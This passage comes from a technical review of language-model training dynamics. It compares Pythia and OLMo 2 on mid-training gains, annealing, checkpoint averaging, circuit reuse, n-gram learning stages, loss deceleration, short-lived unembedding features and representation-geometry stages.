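| AGIEval (admission exams) | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 48.2 → 54.2 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
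| MMLU | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 31.2 → 35.1 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
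| Average | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 58.9 → 68.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

For the 7B, GSM8K and DROP together account for almost two thirds of the total gain. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which mostly test whether a model can pick a sensible continuation, barely improve. TriviaQA rises by only 3.4 points, so the new data did not greatly increase the 7B's store of facts.

Mid-training makes up for the 7B's smaller size on GSM8K but not on MMLU. After mid-training, the 7B scores 67.5 on GSM8K and 63.7 on MMLU, compared with 56.2 and 72.9 for the 32B before mid-training.

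The 1B's large gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are harder to interpret. Both tests offer lettered answers, and before mid-training the 1B scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, gave the 1B an easier test with lettered answers, in which a passage states the colour of an object and the model picks the matching letter. Accuracy rose from 38% at the end of pretraining to as much as 98% after mid-training. Before mid-training, the 1B often chose the wrong letter even though the passage stated the answer. Some of its gain on MMLU therefore probably comes from familiarity with the format rather than new knowledge. This explanation works less well for the larger models, which already scored far above chance before mid-training.

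### New data or a lower learning rate

Ai2 ran an experiment that partly separates the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. It trained several copies of the 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens for another 50 billion tokens each. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, but the data differed. One copy continued on the original pretraining mix, and the others used trial versions of the Dolmino mix, built around web text that had passed both filters.

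| Data for the last 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before annealing) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original pretraining mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web, papers and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web, papers and maths | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
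| Filtered web, papers, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The run on the original mix shows what annealing does with almost nothing else changed, since the 50 billion tokens it adds are only about 1.3% more text. If the effects add up, annealing accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the full trial mix gains on multiple choice, and 2.0 of the 3.3 points on MMLU. (The paper's text gives the MMLU gain from annealing as 20 points, but the scores in its table differ by 2.0.) It accounts for 1.3 of the 7.0 points on written answers and none of the 18 on GSM8K. The maths gain therefore comes from the new data, while more than half of the MMLU gain would have appeared without it.

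Adding instruction data raised the GSM8K score by 17.5 points, even though that mix had no dedicated maths source. The pretrained 7B may already have been able to do more of the arithmetic than its score suggested, and may have learned from the instruction data to work through a question and give an answer. The instruction data could also contain some worked arithmetic. Combining instruction and maths data gave a slightly lower score than maths data alone, but with 200 questions the sampling error on each score is about three points.

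This experiment has no run with the new data at a constant learning rate, so it cannot show whether the maths data would have worked equally well without annealing, or whether the data and annealing reinforce each other.

### Short anneals on maths data

To choose the maths sources, Ai2 ran 19 much shorter anneals from the finished 7B pretraining checkpoint, mixing maths with ordinary web text. One run used only 576 million tokens, about 0.015% as many as pretraining, and about 200 million of them were maths. GSM8K accuracy on the 200 questions rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU went from 59.8 to 60.1. In so short a run, the model more likely learned to use and set out what it already knew than learned arithmetic from scratch. However, the maths data included the GSM8K training questions and altered copies of them, so practice on very similar questions could explain much of the gain.

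Two other short runs used the collection of word problems with Python solutions. The score fell slightly, to 25.0, when the solutions were left as annotated code, but rose to 65.5 when they were rewritten in plain English. Both runs lowered the learning rate to zero, so neither annealing nor exposure to this kind of problem explains the difference on its own. However, the rewritten data was twice as long, and the rewriting model may have added reasoning that the code left out.

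MMLU, by contrast, rose roughly with the length of these runs. It reached 61.4 after 6.4 billion tokens and 62.1 after 12.6 billion, and about half the text was maths in both cases. This fits the result from the original pretraining mix, where a longer anneal without any new data gave 61.8.

### What averaging contributes

For each of six trial mixes, Ai2 trained three copies of the 7B model on different data orders and compared the averaged model with the best single copy. Across the six mixes, the averaged model scored a mean of about 1.2 points higher on multiple choice and 0.6 higher on MMLU. The gain over a typical copy is probably larger, since these figures compare it with the best one.

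Averaging has a less predictable effect on GSM8K. It raised the score by up to 4 points for four of the mixes and left it unchanged for a fifth, but lowered it from 60.5 to 43.0 for the sixth. That drop is too large to dismiss as sampling error, and it contradicts the paper's caption, which describes averaging as consistently equal or better. The paper does not explain the drop.

The jump in maths does not come from averaging. The best single copies scored between 59.5 and 73.5 across the six mixes, and the 1B gained 40.5 points on GSM8K without averaging. Other gains can also start early in mid-training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that the 7B's accuracy on a word-form task rose from 0.53 to 0.64 within 5 billion tokens, compared with 0.69 for the released average.

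### Controlled experiments on Pythia's architecture

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, provide the closest equivalent to Pythia with mid-training. They trained new models with Pythia's architecture, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. At a set point in training, they began mixing in code, maths, instructions, general questions and answers, or higher-quality web text, while a control run continued on C4 alone. All runs followed the same cosine learning-rate schedule, so differences between a mixed run and its control come from the data.

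They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets and measured the loss. For the 1B model, adding code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and none of the other additions changed it by more than 0.001. Adding maths lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851, while code lowered it by 0.015 and the rest had almost no effect. On a general instruction dataset and a science question dataset, no addition changed the loss by more than 0.018.

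The narrow benefit agrees with the OLMo 2 results for maths. The results differ for instructions, which barely helped the small models but sharply raised OLMo 2 7B's GSM8K score. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues tested models after fine-tuning, which teaches the answer format to every model, including the control. OLMo 2's scores come from base models, which may have practised that format only on the instructions in mid-training. Liu and colleagues also used a smaller share of instructions, 5%.

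Liu and colleagues also measured how similar the added data was to each fine-tuning dataset, using only token frequencies. Gains were larger when the added data was closer than C4 to the fine-tuning dataset, with a correlation of 0.87 for the 70M model. Their models with well-matched mid-training data often forgot less as well. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1B model's loss on C4 was 3.018 with maths in its training mix and 3.134 without. They suggest that mid-training moves the weights closer to values that suit the fine-tuning task, so fine-tuning changes them less.

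When the new data is introduced also matters. In tests with the 70M and 160M models, a mix with 80% code worked best if it began early, but did worse than a mix with 10% code if it began at 105 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt as training goes on. A simpler explanation could be the learning rate, which is only about 10% of its peak at 105 billion tokens. A model that starts on code at this point has trained for longer, but its updates from then on are also much smaller. Separating the two effects would require introducing code late while keeping the learning rate high.

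The same problem affects their comparison between mixed data and a complete switch to specialised data. The mixed runs did better, but they received the specialised data earlier. For code, the mix began at 12.6 billion tokens, near the peak learning rate, and the complete switch came at 83 billion, when the rate was a third of its peak. OLMo 2 shows that late data can still have a large effect, since Ai2 introduced its maths data when the 7B model's learning rate had fallen to 19% of its peak.

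### Changes inside the model

Li and Subramani also tracked the 1B's circuits, the parts of the network that contribute most to a particular answer, through eight pretraining checkpoints and two mid-training runs. For each of 500 examples per task, they estimated how much each of the model's 272 attention heads and feedforward blocks contributed, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They then measured reuse, the share of an example's circuit made up of parts that appear in at least 95% of the circuits for that task.

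Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and reuse stayed at or below 26% for the rest of pretraining. The learning rate at 399 billion tokens was still nearly 99% of its peak, so annealing did not cause this decline.

Mid-training increased reuse on one task and reduced it on another. On the task of picking a colour's letter, reuse rose from no more than 15% in later pretraining to 30–33%. On the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, it fell from 19–26% to 7%.

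To find out whether the shared parts mattered, Li and Subramani switched them off and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without shared parts}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For larger circuits, containing the top 30% of parts, necessity on the name task was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of pretraining, then fell to 9% to 13% after mid-training. The model may have spread the task over more parts or started using different parts for different sentences. On the other tasks, necessity is not very informative about pretraining because accuracy was near chance, leaving little performance to lose. Both mid-training runs changed the data and learning rate together, so their effects on the circuits cannot be separated.

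In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) studied the 1B model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. They collected example sentences for different senses of common words such as "break" and "run", and compared how the words' vectors clustered at 15 pretraining and 15 mid-training checkpoints. During pretraining, the clustering moved unevenly away from that of the untrained model. During mid-training, it differed between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate approached zero.

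This is what we would expect from the river valley picture, in which the weights settle as their random movement dies down. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because a learning rate near zero hardly moves the weights, so successive checkpoints must end up alike on almost any measure. Ashoff and Rodu did not compare their results with an anneal on the original data, so the new text could also have contributed.

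At least one property of OLMo 2 stays the same after mid-training. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares a model's loss with its entropy, the average uncertainty in its own predictions. The two are equal on average in Pythia, and in all four sizes of OLMo 2 both before and after mid-training. This means that, averaged over text like the text they last trained on, these models are about as uncertain as their errors warrant. Because the equality holds only on average, a model could still be overconfident on some kinds of text and underconfident on others.

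### Is mid-training a developmental stage?

Mid-training loosely fits the definition of a developmental stage, because both behaviour and internal structure change within a short stretch of training. But Ai2 decides when it begins and what it contains. In the experiments with different peak learning rates, Ai2 switched to selected data after 2 trillion tokens instead of 4. When Ai2 annealed the 7B on the original mix, the GSM8K score did not rise, so the model was not about to make the jump without the selected data.

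Pretraining also improves maths, but more slowly. Before any Dolmino data, GSM8K scores ranged from 3.3 for the 1B to 56.2 for the 32B, which had more parameters and was trained on more text. Mid-training therefore speeds up or brings out a skill that larger models partly acquire without it. When that skill jumps in OLMo 2 depends on Ai2's recipe, so researchers should not expect to find the same jump in Pythia. The closest OLMo 2 equivalent of a finished Pythia model is the 7B that Ai2 annealed on the original pretraining mix, because its learning rate fell without a change of data.

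## The earliest stages: word statistics, slowing loss and short-lived features

Within the first few billion tokens, long before mid-training, a model goes from random guesses to something resembling English. This period is about 1% of Pythia's training and 0.1% of OLMo 2 7B's. The learning rate is still rising or near its peak, so annealing cannot cause these early changes. The gaps in OLMo 2's early checkpoints are a bigger obstacle to testing whether Pythia's findings hold.

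### From word frequency to longer n-grams

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. To guess the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", the simplest statistic is how often "mat" occurs in the training text at all, which is its unigram probability, or frequency. A bigram estimate uses one word of context and counts how often "mat" follows "the". A 5-gram estimate uses four words of context, "cat sat on the". In general,

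$$P(x_t \mid x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1}) = \frac{c(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)}{c(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

where *c* is the number of times a run of words occurs in the training text. Longer n-grams are more informative but rarer, so when a long run never occurs, the estimate falls back on a shorter one.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares n-gram probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints. Many came from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the repeated runs with new seeds, and others came from two sizes of GPT-2. The researchers also trained small Mamba, RWKV and Pythia-style Transformer models on identical text. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward, whereas a Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier words. Each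 checkpoint assigned probabilities to about 78,000 words in web sentences that none of the models had trained on. The n-gram counts came from each model's own training corpus.

In every family, the models' predictions first matched word frequency, then bigrams, trigrams and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones weakened, especially in larger models. Repeated runs gave almost the same curves. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the small Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, so the sequence does not depend on attention.

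Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the probability that a model gives a word from three simple quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. When the effect of word frequency peaked, the three together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed at half or more, even in the largest Pythia models.

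The 98% figure therefore describes a brief early period in which a model does little more than reproduce word frequencies. The later figure is weaker evidence that a trained model relies on n-grams, since any good predictor of English will agree with 5-gram counts on many words. Late in training, though, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified.

All the models went through the stages in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage earlier than smaller ones, while the smaller GPT-2 model was earlier than the larger one. The models trained on OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data, used about 0.5 million tokens per step, compared with Pythia's 2 million. They still generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, so they reached the stages after less than a quarter as many tokens. Pythia's timing, in steps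 or in tokens, is therefore a poor guide to when another model will reach each stage.

None of these runs is longer than Pythia's or includes mid-training, and the Mamba and RWKV models saw only about 2 billion tokens. These limits matter less for the early stages, because a run of several trillion tokens also passes through its first billion. The match with n-grams also correlates with the geometry of a model's internal vectors. The study doesn't show whether that match keeps weakening over trillions of tokens, or whether a newer architecture, data mix or batch size changes the sequence of stages.

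### Word frequency in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this n-gram analysis on OLMo 2 or OLMo 3. The nearest test is in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where models compared pairs of countries, people, films and other things. For example, Brazil has a larger area than France, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's pretraining text, so a model that goes by frequency answers France when asked which is larger.

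At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's choices from three factors: how often the text so far had mentioned each name, which name came first in the prompt, and the true values. They judged each factor's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

In small models trained for the study, word frequency mattered most at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Adding examples of the comparison task to the training text did not change this early stage. Choosing text that mentioned all countries about equally often made the stage much weaker, which is good evidence that the uneven word frequencies of ordinary text cause it. Word frequencies in OLMo 2's web text are just as uneven, so the stage should appear in OLMo 2 too.

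At the first OLMo 2 32B checkpoint tested, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the most important factor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer is the smaller, older or poorer of the two. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those versions, so early knowledge of the right answers cannot explain the pattern.

The effect was weaker than in the small models, and Chan and colleagues suspected that the first public checkpoints came too late to show its peak, so they reran the first 1,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B from scratch. On most of the nine tasks, frequency was already the leading factor at step 200, followed later by a preference for one position in the prompt. The 32B model began to use the true values at about 400 billion tokens and the 13B at about 1 trillion, but the 1B and 7B never did during pretraining.

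So OLMo 2 goes through an early word-frequency stage, at least on this kind of question. The test cannot show whether bigrams and longer n-grams follow in the same order as in Pythia.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction inside a model that encodes how common each word is. In Pythia, this direction is absent before training and forms within a few thousand steps. The released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also have it, but their finished weights don't show when it formed.

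### The bend in the loss curve

The loss falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that the change is fairly abrupt. On a plot with logarithmic scales for both loss and training steps, the curve looks like two straight lines with a bend between them. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step *T* is approximately

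$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

where *t<sub>d</sub>* is the step at which the bend occurs, *L<sub>d</sub>* is the loss there, and *r<sub>d</sub>* is the steepness of the second line.

They trained six models of 14 to 472 million parameters on about 130 billion tokens of OLMo data. They also fitted the curve to the published losses of two first-generation OLMo models.

| Model | Step of the bend | Loss at the bend | Steepness afterwards | Final loss |
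|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| First OLMo 1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| First OLMo 7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

In the 14M model, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 11% before the bend and by 0.9% after it. In the OLMo 7B, it lowers the loss by about 18% before and 3.6% after. A larger model therefore reaches a lower loss before its improvement slows, and its improvement slows less. The step at which the bend occurs changes much less with size. Some of the gap between the OLMo models and the others comes from OLMo's larger batches and longer training sequences.

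Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to what they call zero-sum learning, in which improving the predictions for some tokens makes others worse. They measure it as

$$D = 1-\frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i\left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

where Δ*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the change in the loss on token *i* between two checkpoints. *D* is 0 if every token improves and close to 1 if gains and losses almost cancel. If the loss falls by 0.5 on one token and rises by 0.4 on another, the net change is 0.1 out of a total movement of 0.9, so *D* is 0.89.

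Around the bend, *D* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone made progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes also shrank, but this slowed progress only by a factor of 1.5. The team traced the cancellation to the gradients, which give the direction in which each token's loss would pull the weights. By the time of the bend, the pulls from different tokens almost cancelled. Sharpness fell during the bend, which is evidence against the rival explanation that the loss landscape becomes so steep that each step overshoots for some tokens. Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, possibly because they have more weights on which different tokens agree.

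This account locates the slowdown better than it explains its cause. The overall change in loss equals the average size of the individual changes multiplied by 1 − *D*, so a rise in *D* has to slow progress. Gradients also cancel exactly at any minimum of the average loss, so some of the growing cancellation is expected as training approaches one. It remains unclear why the cancellation sets in so abruptly.

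The learning rate schedule does not create the bend. The main runs held the learning rate constant after warmup, and the bend also appeared when the team repeated them with a cosine schedule. The cosine runs had a steeper second line and a lower final loss (2.69 instead of 2.80 for the 472M model), as expected from annealing. Their fitted bends were up to about 1,400 steps earlier, but this is probably a side effect of fitting a line to the annealed part of the curve, since the cosine had lowered the learning rate by only about 0.1% at step 5,000.

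Batch size matters more for timing. When Mircea and colleagues raised it from 1 million to 4 million tokens in a 144M model, the bend stayed near step 5,000 but moved from roughly 5 billion to 20 billion tokens. If the same holds for newer models, a bend at step 5,000 would come at about 10 billion tokens in Pythia and 42 billion in OLMo 2 32B, even if the larger model learned no more slowly per step. This is only a rough guide, since warmup and the optimizer also matter. With the Muon optimizer, the bend came at about step 1,600.

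The tests covered the OLMo architecture and a GPT-2-style model trained on different data, but not Pythia or OLMo 2. The two older OLMo models each trained on more than two trillion tokens, and the simple formula still predicted their final losses to within 1%. This supports the two-line shape for long runs, but not the explanation, because these models have too few early checkpoints for the team to measure the cancellation.

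### Short-lived features and missing checkpoints

A lack of early checkpoints can also make two models look different when they are not. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the unembedding matrix, the last step in a language model. The matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers compute a vector from the text, called the hidden state. To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies the token's row by the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products.

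He and colleagues tracked how these rows change over 32 checkpoints per model. They fitted a dictionary of shared directions, called features, so that a few of them could approximate any token's row at any checkpoint. The features are the same at every checkpoint, but their strengths rise and fall during training. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were strong early on and then faded, and in Pythia-160M about 43% did. Early peaks clustered between steps 16 and 128, and most of the fading came between steps 512 and 1,600. The team suggests that these features may belong to the word-frequency stage, but did not test this.

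In OLMo 2 7B, very few features followed this pattern. But its public checkpoints start at step 150, after about 630 million tokens. Pythia has trained on that many tokens by step 300, when its short-lived features have already peaked.

He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to Pythia-1B using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The share of early-fading features fell from 24.1% to 0.02%, although the model was the same. Two other definitions of early-fading, based on how many tokens activate a feature, gave similar results.

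| Definition of early fading | Pythia-1B from step 0 | Pythia-1B from step 256 | OLMo 2 7B from step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feature | 24.1% | 0.02% | Few |
| Use of the feature, strict | 6.5% | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| Use of the feature, loose | 41.0% | 0.057% | 0.595% |

A stage can therefore seem to disappear because no checkpoints were saved during it. When the team kept the original dictionary but looked only at steps after 256, 25.4% of its features still faded. The later weights are therefore enough to show the fading, but the method needs the early weights to learn these features, so leaving those checkpoints out hides the features as well as their peaks.

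This control shows that missing checkpoints could explain the difference, but not that they do. According to He and colleagues, OLMo 2's unembedding may really develop more steadily, or a dictionary shared across checkpoints may overlook weak features that exist only early in training. The tokenizer, data, optimizer and checkpoint spacing also differ. Even with the control, Pythia did not look like OLMo 2. In the refitted dictionary, 91% of features were strongest at the first checkpoint and never fell below half that strength, while most OLMo 2 features peaked late.

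Model size could also explain the difference between Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 7B. Pythia-6.9B, the closest match to OLMo 2 7B in size, has no early-fading features even with all its early checkpoints included. The shares also depend on the dictionary settings, ranging from 7% to about 46% in Pythia-160M. The difference between Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 7B is therefore poor evidence that longer training or a newer recipe removes short-lived features.

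Grammar is a second case. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms was flat at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The earliest OLMo 2 7B checkpoint tested was from step 1,000, about 4.2 billion tokens into training. The flat part would have been long over by then, which could explain why OLMo 2 appeared to skip it. OLMo 3 has the same gap, because it has no public pretraining checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. Short reruns like the one Chan and colleagues did for the 1B could fill these gaps with little compute.

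### Dating changes in the unembedding

He and colleagues also looked for the period when the unembedding changes most. In Pythia, it falls between steps 512 and 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens), and the result was the same for 20 of 21 dictionaries. In OLMo 2 7B, the strongest candidate is between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (38 to 117 billion tokens), but it did not stand out clearly from chance. The two periods are much closer as a fraction of pretraining, at 0.4–1.1% for Pythia and 1–3% for OLMo 2 7B.

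Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found a similar pattern in word vectors, which stopped changing much about a third of the way through each run, after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3. However, the researchers measured similarity to the final checkpoint, and that similarity always reaches its maximum at the end of the run. A later plateau in a longer run therefore doesn't show that the model learned word meanings more slowly.

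The unembedding also affects when other early changes appear to happen, because researchers usually test a model through its outputs. By step 512, a simple classifier could use Pythia-6.9B's hidden states to tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model itself still chose between "is" and "are" at chance.

He and colleagues then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. Raising that rate sixteenfold moved a typical feature's peak from step 128 to step 32, and the outputs caught up with the hidden states sooner. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06. They ran each setting only once, and the unembedding makes up a much larger share of such a small model than of a larger one. Still, if an early skill shows up in OLMo 2's outputs at a different time than in Pythia's, the reason may be how fast the unembedding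 learns rather than when the rest of the model acquired the skill.

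## Three stages in the geometry of representations

The hidden states passed to the unembedding also change as a group during training. At some points they vary across texts in many independent directions, and at others mostly in a few. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence of collapse, expansion and compression in Pythia and OLMo 2. In OLMo 2 7B, however, part of the sequence seems to repeat late in training.

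### Measuring how many directions a model uses

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 pieces of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through every checkpoint and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token. Each text gives one point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is 4,096 for OLMo 2 7B. The covariance matrix of these points has *d* eigenvalues, *σ*<sub>1</sub>, *σ*<sub>2</sub> and so on, ordered from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along one of *d* perpendicular directions.

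The effective rank, called RankMe, turns these eigenvalues into a single number:

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variance along direction *i*. RankMe is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and *d* if it is spread evenly over all *d* directions.

The eigenvalue decay exponent *α* measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. It comes from fitting a power law:

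$$\sigma_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

A larger *α* means that the first few directions hold more of the variance. The table shows three made-up spectra with four directions each.

| Spectrum | Shares of the variance | *α* | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 4.00 |
| Spread out | 36%, 25%, 21%, 18% | 0.5 | 3.86 |
| Concentrated | 70%, 18%, 8%, 4% | 2 | 2.43 |

RankMe usually falls when *α* rises. RankMe's upper limit depends on *d*, so its values are not directly comparable between narrow and wide models. Scaling every hidden state by the same factor changes neither measure.

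### Collapse, expansion and compression

At the start of training, RankMe falls quickly as the hidden states collapse onto a few directions. It then rises two- to threefold and later falls again as the variance concentrates along the leading directions. Li and colleagues call these stages "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The loss falls almost steadily through all three stages.

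They found the sequence in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. It also appeared in intermediate layers, and when they changed the number, length or source of the texts. So it is probably not a product of how they measured it, and it does not depend on Pythia's data, tokenizer or normalisation.

During the collapse, the models also write repetitive text. Li and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 7B with a sentence about an old map on a wooden table. After 1,000 training steps, the model repeated that the table was large. After 920,000 steps, it described the map's markings in ordinary English.

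### Dating the collapse

Li and colleagues mark the stages on plots but give no token counts for the boundaries. Other measurements narrow down when the collapse happens. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) had each model generate eight tokens in answer to each of 100 science questions and measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states behind those tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150, the first public checkpoint after step 0, and 0.43 at step 600.

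*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the dimension of the hidden states of all the tokens within a document. Its measure, (Σ*σ<sub>i</sub>*)²/Σ*σ<sub>i</sub>*², equals *k* when the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, as RankMe does. In Pythia-1.4B, the dimension dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. The paper places the change from untrained to trained behaviour between steps 256 and 512.

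| | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states nearly parallel | Within a few steps | Step 150 |
| Change towards trained behaviour | Steps 256–512 (1.4B model) | Steps 150–600 |
| The same in tokens | 0.5–1.1 billion | 0.6–2.5 billion |
| The same as a share of pretraining | 0.2–0.4% | 0.02–0.06% |
| End of learning-rate warmup | Step 1,430 (3.0 billion tokens) | Step 2,000 (8.4 billion tokens) |

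The two ranges overlap in steps and tokens, but OLMo 2's is several times smaller as a share of pretraining. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the absolute amount of training rather than the total length of the run. This comparison is rough because the two rows use different measures. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the vectors share a large common part, while RankMe removes that part before measuring the spread. OLMo 2 7B also still produced repetitive text at step 1,000, after the similarity had fallen, though a weak model can do this for other reasons.

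The evidence shows that compression follows expansion in both families, but not whether it starts after the same number of tokens in each.

### Learning-rate warmup or early learning?

Li and colleagues note that the collapse happens while the learning rate is rising. The two may not be connected, since every run also sees its first data then. In OLMo 2 7B, the cosine similarity had already dropped by step 600, when the learning rate was 30% of its peak, so the end of warmup cannot have caused that drop.

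The same loss-plateau study found the collapse in small Transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, where the model had to repeat a single symbol, one training step raised the average similarity to about 0.5. The study suggests that repetitive output comes first because it is easy to learn. That explanation does not depend on a gradual rise in the learning rate.

He et al. halved the warmup of a 31-million-parameter model from 1,430 to 715 steps, and the timing of the unembedding's early changes stayed the same. They did not test the effect on hidden states. Early learning is therefore a better explanation for the collapse than the warmup schedule, but a firmer answer would need runs with different warmups and RankMe measured every few steps.

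### A second expansion in OLMo 2

Li and colleagues saw signs of another expansion followed by another compression late in OLMo 2 7B's pretraining. They say more pretraining may have caused this, but still describe the three stages as universal. The evidence supports the narrower claim that collapse, expansion and compression come first and in that order, but not that compression is a language model's final state.

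OLMo 2 1B may follow a similar pattern. Across its checkpoints, lower RankMe was associated with higher accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test. But in a separate fine-tuning experiment on the same model, Li and colleagues report that RankMe rose with longer pretraining. These results are compatible if the experiments covered different parts of the run. The rise probably came late, since Li and colleagues call the later checkpoints in the fine-tuning experiment "overtrained".

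A falling learning rate may not explain the second expansion, since Pythia's learning rate also falls most of the way from its peak and its models' representations compress during that time. But the same decline in OLMo 2 7B takes place over trillions of tokens, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. Measuring RankMe in SmolLM3 or Apertus during their long period at a constant learning rate would be a better test.

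Pythia's training run may be too short to show changes that appear later in longer runs. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that the first OLMo 1B became better at acquiring new knowledge until about step 118,000, 15% of the way through its training, and then became worse. Pythia-1.4B trains on about a tenth as many tokens, so it finishes before reaching the corresponding point.

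Li and colleagues do not report separately on mid-training. When they followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through post-training, supervised fine-tuning raised RankMe and reinforcement learning lowered it. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes instructions, so mid-training might also raise RankMe, but annealing happens at the same time and could have its own effect.

### Links to memorised word sequences and test scores

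Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which works like the n-gram estimates described earlier but always uses the longest preceding run of words that occurs in the training text. They calculated the probability that each model gave to each answer in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and measured how well the two models agreed on which answers were more likely.

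Agreement rose during expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. In 72% of cases the ∞-gram model used four or fewer tokens of context, so the measure mostly captures short phrases. This fits the earlier finding that Pythia moves from word frequencies to longer n-grams, but nobody has measured this on OLMo 2.

Accuracy on SciQ rose during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression, at about the time agreement with the ∞-gram model stopped growing. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were then learning to combine information over longer stretches of text. But TriviaQA also requires factual knowledge, so the models could just have been learning more facts.

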